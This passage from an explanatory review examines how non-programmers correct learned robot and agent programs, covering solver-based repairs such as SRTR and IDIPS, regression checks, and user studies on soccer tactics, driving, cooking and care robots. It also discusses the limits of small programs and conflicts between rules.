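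But if the bowl is somewhere else tomorrow, the corrected cup position may be wrong again, because the plan is a fixed sequence and none of its primitives tests a condition or repeats a step. The soccer and driving programs keep checking the situation as they run, so an edit to either one can keep working when the situation changes.

SHRIMP also corrects some errors itself before the user sees the plan. If the plan would put the gripper too far from an object to grasp it, SHRIMP replaces the position with the one measured by the camera. If the arms would come too close together, it adds a step to pull them back. *RoboCritics* (2026) involves the user more in such repairs. Its software checks a robot's movements for collisions, excessive joint speeds and unsafe positions, explains any problems, and offers a button that sends them to a language model to fix. The checks help with faults that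 a novice might not recognise, but they can't detect that the user wanted the cup on the other side.

### Letting a solver find the smallest change

When a language model repairs a program, users have no guarantee that it followed the correction or left the rest of the program unchanged. A constraint solver, the kind of software that found the thresholds for the soccer robots in the section on examples, can provide stronger guarantees.

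*Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) presents SRTR, a method for correcting robots that switch from one action to another at the wrong moment. The user picks a moment from a recording and says what the robot should have done. SRTR then adjusts the numbers in the program.

In their example, a soccer robot keeps moving towards a ball when it should kick. To kick, it has to pass four tests, and these are the values at the moment the user picked:

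| Test | Recorded value | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming error | 3 degrees | below 3.6 | pass |
| Distance to the ball | 50 | below the maximum distance, 80 | pass |
| Sideways distance to the ball | 40 | below half the maximum distance | fail |
| Time since the last kick | 3 | above 2 | pass |

The robot fails the third test because half of 80 is 40, and 40 isn't below 40. SRTR fills in the recorded values and treats the changes to the program's numbers as unknowns. The third test becomes

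40 < 0.5 × (80 + change)

Any increase, however small, satisfies this. The solver raises the maximum distance from 80 to 80.5, and the user doesn't need to know that this number exists.

A person might instead have fixed the fault by widening the viewing angle. The "half" in the third test comes from that angle, which is 30 degrees and has a sine of 0.5. SRTR leaves the angle alone because its solver can't handle an unknown inside a sine. It therefore finds the smallest change only among the numbers that the solver can adjust.

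If the user gives several corrections, no set of numbers may satisfy them all. SRTR therefore minimises

H × number of corrections ignored + total size of the changes

where H is a penalty that somebody sets in advance. Suppose a robot kicks when the ball is closer than 80, and the user says that it should also have kicked at 90 and at 130. Satisfying only the first correction takes a change of about 10, and satisfying both takes about 50.

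| | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore both corrections | 40 | 200 |
| Satisfy only the one at 90 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 100 = 110 |
| Satisfy both | 50 | 50 |

With H at 20, the formula's total is lowest when the software ignores the correction at 130, even though nothing contradicts that correction. A user would find that baffling, so the software should at least report which corrections it ignored. The formula also adds changes measured in different units, so a change of one radian (about 57 degrees) in the aim counts as much as a change of one unit of distance or one second.

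SRTR needed few corrections. In simulation, two corrections raised an attacking robot's success rate from 42 to 89 percent, while an expert who spent half an hour adjusting the numbers by hand reached 44 percent. On a real robot, three corrections raised the rate from about 25 to 73 percent, and two more raised it to about 85 percent. Saying "it should have kicked here" takes no coding skill. But some single corrections had little effect in the tests, and Holtz and colleagues designed the method for roboticists, who may be better than non-programmers at picking informative moments.

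Timing is harder to correct when the robot acts too early. If the user says "don't kick here", the smallest change may delay the kick by only a fraction of a second. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) describes a later version of the method that lets the user continue the run in simulation from that moment, without the robot kicking, and say when it should kick. Every moment in between then counts as a correction against kicking. When corrections conflict, this version can also offer several repairs for the user to choose from.

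### Adding a condition when new numbers aren't enough

SRTR assumes that the program's structure is right and only its numbers are wrong. *Iterative Program Synthesis for Adaptable Social Navigation* (Holtz, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) deals with programs that lack a condition. Its method, IDIPS, corrects the program of a robot that shares office corridors with people and can stop, go on alone, follow someone or pass them. The user takes over with a joystick to show the robot what to do, then labels the moments when it should have switched actions.

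IDIPS first looks for the fault by checking each test in the program against the demonstrations. It collects the demonstrated moments when the test should be true and those when it should be false, and calculates the share for which the test gives the correct result. If that share is too low, IDIPS adjusts the test's numbers with SRTR. If that isn't enough, it adds a condition to the test, using "or" if the test is false when it should be true and "and" if it is true when it should be false. IDIPS searches for the new condition that best fits the demonstrations.

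Suppose the robot goes on alone whenever the nearest person is more than 2 metres away, and drives up to a closed door. The user's demonstrations show it going on alone with people 3 and 6 metres away, and stopping at a closed door with the nearest person 5 metres away. No distance works as a threshold, because the robot should go at 3 and 6 but stop at 5. The test is true when it should be false, so IDIPS adds an "and":

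```
before: if the nearest person is more than 2 m away: go on alone
after:  if the nearest person is more than 2 m away and the door is open: go on alone
```

Holtz and colleagues tried the repair for closed doors on two programs, one learned from polite demonstrations and one from hurried ones. In simulation, the polite program's success rate rose from 2 to 100 percent and the hurried program's from 7 to 84 percent. On a real robot, each repaired program succeeded in all ten runs. Extending tests also helped adapt a program to different preferences. When the researchers used hurried demonstrations to adapt the polite program, changing its numbers and extending its tests shortened journeys more than changing the numbers alone.

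Searching again from scratch might produce a shorter program, but the researchers warn that the new program might do worse on demonstrations the old one handled correctly.

### Checking a fix against old cases

Even the smallest change can break something. Suppose the soccer robot from the section on examples has learned, from the same four moments, to kick when the ball is closer than 150. The user now sees it fail to kick at 170 and corrects it. The smallest repair raises the threshold to just over 170, say 171. Replaying the old moments through the new program reveals a problem:

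| Distance | Ball's speed | What the user wants | Threshold of 150 | Threshold of 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | kick | kick | kick |
| 140 | 40 | kick | kick | kick |
| 160 | 80 | don't kick | don't kick | **kick** |
| 300 | 10 | don't kick | don't kick | don't kick |
| 170 (new) | 5 | kick | **don't kick** | kick |

The repair fixes the new case but breaks the one at 160, and no single threshold can satisfy both. The speeds suggest a way out. At 160 the ball was moving fast, and at 170 it was almost still. This program gets all five cases right:

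```
if distance < 150, or (distance < 180 and the ball's speed < 20): kick
```

A non-programmer can check whether a correction has broken earlier behaviour without reading the program. The software can store every example and correction, run each new version of the program on them, and show the user only the moments where the program's choice has changed from right to wrong. It can also use old cases while making the repair. The 2020 version of SRTR lets users add moments from successful runs to the corrections, and the solver tries to preserve the program's choices in them. However, the solver gives these moments no more weight than new corrections, so it may still change a choice that was right.

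InterPReT has some of this protection because it refits the numbers to all the stored demonstrations. But it minimises the total error, which can be low even when the program now gets one moment badly wrong.

In software engineering, a *regression* is a change that makes a previously passing test fail, and language models that write code introduce many of them. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that models still struggle to avoid regressions over many rounds of changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through chains of requests, and regressions were the most common first failure for every model, at 37 to 55 percent. In nearly nine out of ten places where an existing test broke, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own work. These programs were much larger than a driving policy, but a user who gives InterPReT one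 instruction after another creates the same kind of chain.

Telling the model to edit only one part isn't a reliable safeguard. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examined records of a coding agent that revises its own code and found that a typical revision repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In further experiments, small language models revised either their own written instructions or a library of code. In two of three settings, revisions limited to one part broke more correct answers than complete rewrites did.

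Locking an essential part of the instructions so that the model couldn't change it seems to have helped more. When a model could rewrite the line that controlled the length and format of its answers, revisions to a sound set of instructions lowered scores by 19 percentage points on average. In a later experiment with that line locked, revisions lowered scores by at most about 1 point, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. The designer of a household robot could similarly lock the rule that stops the arm when someone comes close.

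Replaying old cases also has limits, because it covers only recorded situations and checks one decision at a time. If the new program kicks where the old one kept moving, the recording can't show what would have happened next, so the user also needs to run the program in a simulator or on the robot. Replay can help the user reject a bad repair, but it doesn't produce a good one. Rong He tried screening revisions against a separate set of questions, and how much this helped varied by setting.

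When a repair conflicts with an old case, it may be right to drop the old case, because the user may have made a mistake while demonstrating or may now want something different. In the corridor experiments, the polite program matched 92 percent of the polite demonstrations and still matched 81 percent of the hurried ones. Someone who switches from one style to the other will therefore probably want to keep most of the old cases and discard a few. The software can't determine which to discard, so it has to show the user the conflicting moments and let them choose.

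## Do non-programmers' corrections improve the behaviour?

In several user studies, people improved a learned program by correcting it, but not reliably, and they often felt more successful than their measured results showed. The studies were small, with 12 to 50 people each, and most gave participants 30 to 75 minutes to learn a new system and teach it something. They also made different comparisons. A program may improve because of what the user said, because the software tried again, or because other software detected the mistake.

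### Before and after feedback

Kim and colleagues tested their soccer system by comparing each program before and after its teacher corrected it. Twenty competitive players each taught a tactic, such as luring a defender away, then inspected the program and could give feedback. To keep sessions to an hour, the researchers allowed at most one round of feedback on the diagram and one on the replays. Sixteen players gave one round in total, three gave two and one gave none.

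The players graded the programs themselves. For *correctness*, they watched replays and marked them against a list of requirements, such as passing to a teammate and scoring. For *completeness*, they drew a diagram of the tactic they had in mind and compared it with the program's diagram:

completeness = boxes and arrows in both diagrams ÷ boxes and arrows in the player's drawing

If a player draws five boxes and five arrows, and the program's diagram contains four of those boxes and three of those arrows, completeness is 7 ÷ 10, or 70 percent. Extra boxes do not lower the score, so a cluttered diagram can still score 100 percent. However, five players complained that the larger diagrams were hard to interpret.

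| Measure | Average before | Average gain | Players in the calculation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 76.6% | 16.7 points | 12 | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 70.3% | 6.9 points | 18 | 0.10 |

The gain in correctness does not pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain in completeness does, but Kim and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.06. The calculation covers only 12 of the 20 players. If the other eight saw no change, the average gain across all 20 was about 10 points. The players also drew their ideal diagrams after seeing both versions of the program's diagram, so the corrected version may have influenced the drawing used to judge it.

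Correctness rose by a mean of 6.9 points and a median of 9.7, but the changes had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 22 points. The spread can only be that large if some players' programs got worse.

Seven of the 20 players improved on neither measure. Four of them had a program that got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the software didn't show them which condition it was. Two wanted the virtual player to run in a curve, which none of the available primitives could produce. The other two cases were the repairs, mentioned earlier, in which the language model deleted parts the player wanted. (One player had two of these problems.)

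How well the players first explained the tactic seems to have mattered too. Of the ten players whose first program scored above 80 percent on at least one measure, nine had said why they made their moves, and seven had described more than one way the situation could develop, such as what to do if a defender blocks the shot. Among the other ten, seven had left out either the reasons or the alternatives. Giving these details takes no knowledge of code, and a system could prompt for them with questions such as "What should happen if the shot is blocked?" The soccer system never asks such questions and uses the player's explanation as given.

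Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback. The model rewrote each program after receiving the player's comments, and a second attempt might have helped even without them.

Zhu and colleagues had 17 people use InterPReT to teach a simulated racing car through instructions and demonstrations, revising their programs as often as they liked. Each new version scored about 1.2 points higher for speed than the one before, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 2.0. The finished cars averaged about 51. People could add an instruction, a demonstration or both in each revision, so the trend doesn't show which of them helped.

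### Editing compared with only looking

A stronger test lets separate groups do different things with the same program. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play Overcooked-AI with a computer-controlled teammate. In this game, two cooks make and serve soups. In one kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass ingredients across it. The other kitchen is open, so each cook can work alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more points and are easier to make if the cooks hand ingredients over the counter.

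Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen. For three of the five groups, each with ten people, the teammate started with the same small decision tree, which had two possible outcomes in the barrier kitchen and three in the open one. One group could edit the tree between rounds, one could only look at it, and one never saw it. The editors could change the tests, the actions and the probability of each action, and could expand the tree to up to 16 outcomes.

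Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit. Editing it helped in the open kitchen, where editors scored higher than people who could only look, both in their best round and in their last. In the barrier kitchen, editors did not score significantly higher, but with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so editing may still have helped there.

In a fourth group, software retuned the tree for five minutes after each round, using a record of how the person had played. This group also improved from the first round to the last in the open kitchen. Software can therefore adapt a teammate too, though people who edited the tree themselves found the teamwork more fluent.

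In a similar comparison, Schroder and colleagues gave 35 people three versions of the interface to SHRIMP, the system for editing a robot's plan. The most basic version hid the plan. The second listed the main steps. The full version also let people open each step, play the plan back one step at a time and edit the values. In all three, people could type a new request and watch the result in simulation. Each person did one kitchen task, such as setting the table, once with each version.

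People felt more in control with the full version than with the version that hid the plan (an average rating of 3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale, p = 0.007). They also felt they understood the robot better (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.026). But they found the full version more work than the list of steps (37.9 against 29.9 on a standard workload questionnaire, p = 0.002).

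People's success at the tasks did not differ significantly between versions, although they revised their plans an average of 6.9 times with the full version and 3.7 times when the plan was hidden.

That may be partly because the measure was so coarse. The researchers gave one point for each of three parts of the task. When people set the table, for instance, they got a point for placing the spoon anywhere within 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl. Someone who edited the position until it was exactly right got no more credit than someone who only typed "put the spoon next to the bowl". Editing numbers is useful for precise placement, which this score barely measured.

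It's also unclear how much editing contributed to the feeling of control. The full version added editing together with opening the steps and stepping through the plan, so their effects can't be separated. The version with the list of main steps did not differ significantly from either of the others in felt control. Some people who could edit the plan still asked for changes in words. One typed a request to move the cup 12 inches towards the user, although the interface had a field for the cup's position. Schroder and colleagues suggest that people often don't know which part of a plan to change, and that software should guide them to it.

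### Corrected programs compared with neural networks

The cooking study also compared editable programs with a neural network that nobody edited. Its fifth group played with this network, which had trained with a varied set of simulated partners. In the barrier kitchen, people with the network had higher best scores than every other group, including the editors. In the open kitchen, they again beat the people who could only look at the tree, but their lead over the editors wasn't significant.

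The trees started with a large handicap. These are the average scores of the tree and the network with the simulated partners they trained with, before any participant played:

| Teammate | Barrier kitchen | Open kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |

The tree scored 22 percent less than the network in the barrier kitchen and 42 percent less in the open one. Paleja and colleagues trained both by reward, which is harder with a tree, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an editable program would do if it started out as good as the network. The results do suggest that people can partly make up for a poor start by editing, since several editors in the barrier kitchen scored higher in the third and fourth rounds than anyone in the network group.

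In the open kitchen, none of the groups came close to the score of a much simpler solution. The researchers wrote fixed rules for two cooks who share ingredients, and these scored 408. Two scripted cooks who worked separately scored 306, about the same as the trained network. A score of 408 is a demanding target for a person, because the two programs never hesitate or press the wrong key. Still, a cook could explain in one sentence the idea of handing ingredients over the counter, and neither the training nor the participants' edits got the full benefit from it.

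InterPReT did better against its network. While 17 people taught a program with instructions and demonstrations, another 17 taught a small neural network with demonstrations alone. Zhu and colleagues then tested everyone's final car in several conditions:

| Test | Programs' lead in speed score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, normal start | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.040 |
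| Training track, with errors added to the controls | 11.0 | 0.042 |
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 0.034 |

This is the best evidence so far that a program taught by people without much technical background can keep working in situations they never showed it. The known difference between the groups favoured the network. Four of the people who taught the network played video games at least every other day, while none of those who taught a program did.

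Zhu and colleagues call the two groups equivalent on the training track with a normal start. But their equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 9 points either way, more than the 8.1 points they count as a real advantage on new tracks. It would be safer to say they found no clear difference.

They also report that the programs needed less data, 5,455 "demonstrations" against 9,699. Nobody can record thousands of demonstrations in half an hour, so these are almost certainly single moments of driving. The game records 1,000 moments in 40 seconds, so the totals come to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. But people decided when to stop, so the totals show how much they chose to record, not how much each method needed. InterPReT users may also have had less patience left for driving, because they had to wait three to seven minutes each time the language model wrote a new program.

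The networks imitated their teachers more closely than the programs did, with a typical error of about 0.001 compared with 0.02, but the networks drove worse in unfamiliar conditions. A likely reason is that a flexible network also learns its teacher's mistakes, while a short program is too simple to reproduce them.

There is a problem with the main comparison, because the two groups differed in more than the kind of policy. The people who taught the network couldn't give instructions and never saw a summary of the car's strategy. The programs' lead could therefore have come from the words instead of the format. To separate these, the researchers took the demonstrations that InterPReT users had recorded and trained two alternatives on them:

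- A program that the language model wrote without seeing the user's instructions.
- A neural network that received quantities which the language model had picked out from the instructions, such as the distance to the edge of the road.

Both were slower than the full method in every test. The first result means that the users' instructions made the programs better than those the language model produced without them. The instructions averaged only 55 tokens (words or parts of words), and many were as simple as asking the car to stay on the road.

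The second result suggests that the format matters too, since the network did worse even with help from the same instructions. But the comparison was unfair because people had chosen their demonstrations while watching the InterPReT program and correcting its mistakes, so the data suited that program. Nobody watched the alternatives drive or could correct them.

The researchers also excluded one statistical outlier from the averages for all 34 people, a participant whose car was slower than one that only steered left. A product for the public would have users like this too.

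### Improvements that come from the software

When a language model writes the program, other software can check it before the user sees a mistake. In *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), 12 people with little or no experience of programming or robotics typed requests for a simulated care robot. In the basic version, a language model turned each request into a program, which the robot then ran. In the SkillComposer version, before the robot ran the program, a second model judged whether it did what the user had asked and could send it back for revision, with up to five attempts in all. The software also saved recurring sequences of actions and offered them to the first model as new primitives. The screen looked the same in both versions.

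| Task | Success, basic → SkillComposer | Requests typed | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 50% → 92% | 5.8 → 1.9 | 6:09 → 3:20 |
| Prepare a meal | 92% → 92% | 8.2 → 3.2 | 6:10 → 3:59 |
| Feed the person | 75% → 67% | 6.6 → 3.5 | 3:48 → 4:16 |

With 12 people, the increase from 50 to 92 percent means that 11 people succeeded instead of six, and the drop from 75 to 67 percent means that one fewer did. The difference was large in the first task because people made requests, such as swapping the knife and the spoon, that the basic version often couldn't handle until the user broke them down into single movements. People learned to do this over time, which may be why the gap was smaller in the later tasks.

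The feeding task is the most informative about corrections. Near the end, people often had to nudge the robot's hand a little closer or to one side, and checking each new program made them wait longer for it. In separate tests, checking made the model four to five times slower. The checks save time when a request is complicated but add time when the user only wants to move something slightly. For small movements, a number field like SHRIMP's might have worked better than either version.

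Nearly all of the improvement came from the second model's checks. In tests without users, the first model alone got 2 percent of multi-step feeding requests right. Adding the saved sequences raised this to 4 percent, adding the checks instead raised it to 98 percent, and adding both raised it to 100 percent. The saved sequences also shortened the programs from 10.4 steps to 5.5, which could help a reader. But the participants never edited the programs. They saw a list of the robot's actions with an explanation and typed another request. The study therefore shows that better checking leaves people with less to correct, but it provides little evidence of how well they correct a program.

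The checks in *RoboCritics* cover physical dangers, such as collisions and joints that move too fast. In its study of 18 people, those who had the checks produced programs that had fewer safety violations and ran better than those made by people using a similar interface without the checks. Users needed little knowledge to make the repairs, because robotics experts had already defined what counts as dangerous and a language model wrote the changes.

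The researchers also tried giving the model the same safety rules in its instructions and asking it to review its own program. Over three tasks, these programs scored an average of 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 when separate software checked the robot's simulated movements. The model used all five permitted attempts on every task with the separate checks, but stopped after an average of 2.3 when it reviewed its own work. It seems to have often stopped too soon, which is a reason to check what the robot does as well as the code.

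In POLIS, a system from 2023, the machine corrects people's programs instead of people correcting the machine's. In its user study, 27 people wrote programs to play two games, one about landing a spacecraft and one about driving on a highway. A synthesiser then improved the programs substantially by going through each one and replacing a line whenever a different line raised the score. The participants had to write code, so the study isn't evidence about non-programmers. It does show that a machine needs a score to make corrections by itself. Games have scores, but somebody who wants a cup on the other side of the plate, or a tactic played in a particular way, has no score to give the machine and has to tell or show it what is wrong.

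### Feeling in control, understanding and better behaviour

The soccer study provides the clearest evidence that people's impressions are an unreliable guide to performance. Eighteen of the 20 players said that the system was easy to correct, but seven players' programs improved on neither measure, so at least five players found it easy to make corrections that brought no measured improvement. Ratings were also a poor guide to performance in the cooking study. In the barrier kitchen, people with the network scored higher than everyone else but did not rate the teamwork significantly differently from the other groups.

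Feeling in control of a household robot may still make a person more willing to use it and to keep correcting it, and SHRIMP's users did revise their plans more often when they could edit them. But feeling in control doesn't mean the plan is better, and only the score for the finished task can show whether it is.

Understanding is a separate question, and these studies mostly relied on people's own reports of it. SHRIMP's transparency score, for example, measures how much people agreed with statements such as "The robot's behavior is predictable," but they were never asked to predict what the robot would do. The studies of reading showed that people can rate a program highly and still be wrong about what it does.

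The driving study comes closer to a real test, because people said how well they expected their car to perform and Zhu and colleagues then measured it. InterPReT users expected more of their cars on the training track than the other group did (an average rating of 5.4 against 4.3, p = 0.04), although the two groups' cars were about equally fast there from a normal start. Expectations for new tracks did not differ significantly (4.5 against 3.9), even though the programs performed clearly better there. Some InterPReT users may have noticed that their cars coped well with unusual starts on the training track, which would justify part of their confidence. But InterPReT users didn't foresee their programs' main advantage, which was on new tracks, despite having read a summary of how the programs worked.

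It's also unclear how many of the people in these studies were non-programmers. Kim and colleagues describe their players that way, but the selection criteria they list concern soccer and health. Of the 34 people in the driving study, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI algorithms, which is also true of many professional programmers. Most of the people in the cooking study were engineering students. Participants who knew decision trees well improved more in the open kitchen and scored higher in the last round. The editor got an average usability score of 58 out of 100, though some people gave it more than 75 and others less than 35.

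Woods and Seifi selected people with little or no programming experience, but those people typed requests and didn't edit anything themselves. Only the cooking study's participants changed a learned policy's rules by hand, and they were mostly engineers. There is therefore very little direct evidence about the case that matters most for editable programs, in which someone who can't code changes a rule in a learned policy.

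Whether the program format deserves the credit for any improvement depends on what each study held constant:

| Study | What differed | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer tactics | The same program before and after feedback | Whether programs improved, but not why |
| Driving, main comparison | Program or network, with or without instructions and a summary | The effect of the whole system |
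| Driving, retrained alternatives | Program or network, using the same demonstrations | The effect of the format, but nobody taught the alternatives |
| Robot arms | Access to the plan | The effect of the interface |
| Cooking, same tree | Hidden, visible or editable | The effect of seeing and editing a program |
| Cooking, tree or network | The format, and how well the teammate played at the start | Which teammate did better, but not why |
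| Care robot and safety checks | Software that checks the program | The effect of the checks |

The cooking study best isolates the effect of editing, since three groups began with the same tree and differed only in what they could do with it. The retrained alternatives in the driving study come closest to isolating the effect of the format. A full test would have two groups of non-programmers give the same kinds of corrections through the same interface, one group correcting a program and the other a network, with both free to respond to what they saw. None of these studies did that, so they provide much stronger evidence that people can improve a machine's behaviour through a program than that they need a program to do so.

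## What can a small program not hold, and where do corrections fail?

The programs described so far all start from facts that something else has measured, such as the ball's height or the distance to the nearest person. A camera records only the brightness of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and most of those values change when somebody turns on a lamp or moves a cup a little to the left. In Pong, "find the small bright patch" would do as a rule for locating the ball because the background is plain, but no rule that short will find a cup in a cluttered kitchen.

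### Seeing

Robot programs therefore usually call neural networks to recognise objects. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supplies two of them as primitives, one that outlines an object described in words and one that points to it. A line such as "find the red cup" is easy to read, but the network's weights determine which object it returns. If the network mistakes a red bowl for the cup, the program contains no wrong line to correct. The user can add a check, such as "ignore anything wider than 12 centimetres", but the network will keep making the mistake until somebody retrains it.

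Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, show that a robot can sometimes do without such networks. Their programs see with ordinary code, and they succeeded in 70 percent of attempts at 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The code first blanks out the robot's own arms, whose position it calculates from the joint angles. It treats any remaining patch that differs in colour from the table, and whose lower edge rests on it, as a possible object. To locate a point on that edge, it follows a straight line from the camera until the line meets the table:

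position = c + λd, where λ = (table height − camera height) ÷ (vertical part of d)

Here c is the camera's position and d is the line's direction. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the table, and the line drops 0.8 metres for every 0.6 metres it travels sideways. Then λ is −1.2 ÷ −0.8 = 1.5, and the point is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 metres from the spot directly below the camera. Finally, the code moves the object's known shape around until it best covers the patch.

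A person can inspect and correct every step of this. If someone raises the table by 10 centimetres, the code places the point 7.5 centimetres too far away, and changing one number fixes the error. But the method needs the exact shape of every object, the height of the table and details of the cameras, all of which the benchmark publishes. A family that bought a new mug would first have to supply its shape. The program is also large. A *coding agent*, a language model that writes, runs and revises code, built a shared library that supplies 83 percent of the code a new task runs. The user depends on this code instead of an unreadable network, but only a programmer could check it.

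### Moving

Kim and colleagues leave fine motor skill out of their soccer system. A player can say "grasp the ball" but can't say how far each finger joint should bend as the ball starts to slip. It is also unclear which primitives would cover such adjustments for objects of every shape, size and texture.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs for robots and other machines, reports that in 2025 code written by a language model failed every attempt to fold a dress. But such programs are improving quickly. In a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, programs by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9 percent of the time and programs by Claude Opus 5 succeeded 98 percent of the time, with the same robot and the same primitives. Some of the difficulty also came from programs being unable to sense force. When programs could read the force on a real arm,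 they opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten attempts at each. Without force readings, programs by the same model opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once.

A program can call a learned skill where code still falls short. In one test that Li and colleagues cite, a language model's programs succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts. When the programs used a neural network for grasping, 51 attempts succeeded, compared with 32 for the network alone.

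With such a hybrid, the user can correct what the robot picks up, when, and what it does if the cup slips. If the grip itself is clumsy, someone has to retrain the network. A system called ELEVATE automates that step. When a program keeps failing because the robot lacks a movement, a coding agent writes a reward for the movement and trains a new neural controller. The program can then call the controller as a primitive, but nobody can read what is inside it.

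### Small judgements joined by code

The same division of work suits judgements about language. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns an organisation's written policy into a program that checks whether a text follows it. Python does the counting and the logic, and a small language model answers narrow questions, usually with yes or no.

One of their tasks comes from a fitness app. Part of the app writes short coaching messages, and an automated critic judges each message against seven requirements. The program's job is to check the critic. In plain words, it runs roughly like this:

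```
count the words and sentences, and note any limit the message breaks
for each of the other five requirements:
    ask the small model whether the message breaks it, and note every yes
if neither the program nor the critic found a problem: "pass"
else if the critic rejected the message and all its reasons hold up: "fail"
else: "bug"
```

"Bug" means that the critic reached the wrong verdict, or rejected a bad message for a wrong reason.

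The program's record lists every question, the exact text the small model received and its answer. If a result is wrong, the app's manager could find the wrong answer and reword that question in English without touching the code. Nobody can see why the small model answered as it did, but the question is narrow enough to test by itself. Mazza and Levi had language models do the rewording, so we don't yet know how well managers would do it.

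Splitting up the task helped weak models. GPT-5.4 nano got 60 percent of the fitness cases right when it received all the rules at once and 85 percent when it only answered the program's questions. The much stronger GPT-5.5 got 94 percent right without a program.

The programs' answers were also more consistent, which matters to anyone who wants a correction to last. Another task was to identify which parts of a financial dashboard a user was referring to. Over five runs, two open models that ran the program changed their answer at least once in 5 to 7 percent of cases. GPT-5.5, working without the program, did so in 37 percent.

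### Names that don't fit

A program runs the same way whatever its quantities are called, so a wrong name does no harm to the machine and can badly mislead a reader. Suppose a robot's program contains these lines:

```
danger = 1 ÷ distance to the nearest person in metres
if danger > 0.5: slow down
```

The first line defines "danger" as closeness to a person, so the robot slows down for someone asleep in a chair 1.5 metres away but keeps its speed when a child 3 metres away runs towards it. It ignores dogs altogether. Almost anyone would approve of the second line, and an English summary or a box in a diagram might well show only that line.

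Ahmed and colleagues publish programs whose comments don't match the code. According to a comment in their Pong program, the paddle holds the centre position when there is no ball, but the code leaves it where it is. In their Flappy Bird program, the bird is supposed to flap near the top of the screen "only in emergency", according to a comment, but the code has no test for an emergency and only blocks flapping while the bird is rising.

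The best safeguard is to show users the values the program calculates. For example, software could display the value of "danger" beside a recording and pick out the moments when it was highest. A user who sees the sleeper score higher than the running child will know something is wrong without reading any code.

SCOPE automates a similar check. A language model compares each question with the written rule it stands for and invents cases where the two might give different results. Another model looks for rules that the whole program gets wrong. Without these invented cases, accuracy fell from 84 to 78 percent on the fitness task and also dropped on two of the other three tasks.

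### When two sensible rules conflict

Corrections tend to add rules, and rules that make sense alone can conflict. Suppose the householder with the heating controller adds two. One turns the heater off when a window is open, to save money. The other turns it on below 5 degrees, to protect the pipes:

```
if a window is open: heater off
else if temperature < 5: heater on
else if temperature < 19 and hour > 6: heater on
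else: heater off
```

On a frosty night, somebody leaves the bathroom window open and the temperature falls to 3 degrees. The first rule applies, so the heater stays off and the pipes may freeze. Swapping the first two rules would protect the pipes, but the heater might then run all night with the window open. The householder has to decide whether protecting the pipes matters more than saving heat, since neither rule covers that choice. The number of pairs of rules that might conflict grows from 45 with 10 rules to 190 with 20.

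A conflict between two rules can go unnoticed for a long time. The Flappy Bird program begins with a rule against flapping within 80 pixels of the top of the screen. A later rule makes the bird flap when it is about to hit the lower pipe. Suppose the gap between the pipes runs from 20 to 90 pixels below the top, and the bird reaches the pipes at 75 pixels. The pipe rule would make it flap, but the ceiling rule comes first, so the bird sinks towards the lower pipe. The program survived all 20,000 steps of the ordinary game, so gaps that high are probably rare or absent there.

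A constraint solver can look for such conflicts in advance by searching for a situation that meets the conditions of two rules with different actions. It would find the open window at 3 degrees, and the software could then ask the householder what the heater should do, which they could answer without knowing any code. But many overlaps are harmless, because people often put a rule first so that it will override the others. The software would have to choose its questions carefully, or the householder would soon stop answering.

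Length is a problem even without conflicts. Kim and colleagues considered hiding their larger diagrams and relying on replays, but users would have to watch too many replays to see every branch. A program with ten separate yes-or-no choices can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes through it. Kim and colleagues suggest grouping parts of a diagram into larger boxes, which would help only if the boxes were labelled accurately.

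Hu and colleagues limit the side effects of a change to their robots' code by making it optional. One task required lifting an object diagonally because it was close to the wall of a basket. The shared grasping code gained a setting for the lifting direction, which stays at "straight up" unless a task changes it. Older tasks therefore run as before, but the library gets longer with every exception.

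### Corrections the language can't express

Some corrections fail because no program in the language could carry them out. The soccer players who wanted a curved run could explain it clearly, but the system's players could only run straight to a destination. To the user, it looks as if the system ignored the correction. Software should at least report that it lacks the action, so the user doesn't keep rewording the request.

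People can sometimes build a missing action from the actions they have. For example, five straight runs joined end to end would stay within about 12 centimetres of a quarter circle with a radius of 10 metres. But no combination of camera pictures will reliably show how hard a robot is pressing on a drawer, so somebody has to add a sensor.

The same limit applies when a search chooses the numbers. The instructions in Ahmed and colleagues' motor-control method tell the language model to list possible features freely, because "a term you failed to propose can never be used".

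Designers also have to decide how much each primitive should do. Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven robot tasks. The models did better with large ready-made primitives than when they had to assemble the same actions from small parts. But the small parts allowed programs that the large primitives couldn't express, such as one that tries another way to find an object when the first way fails.

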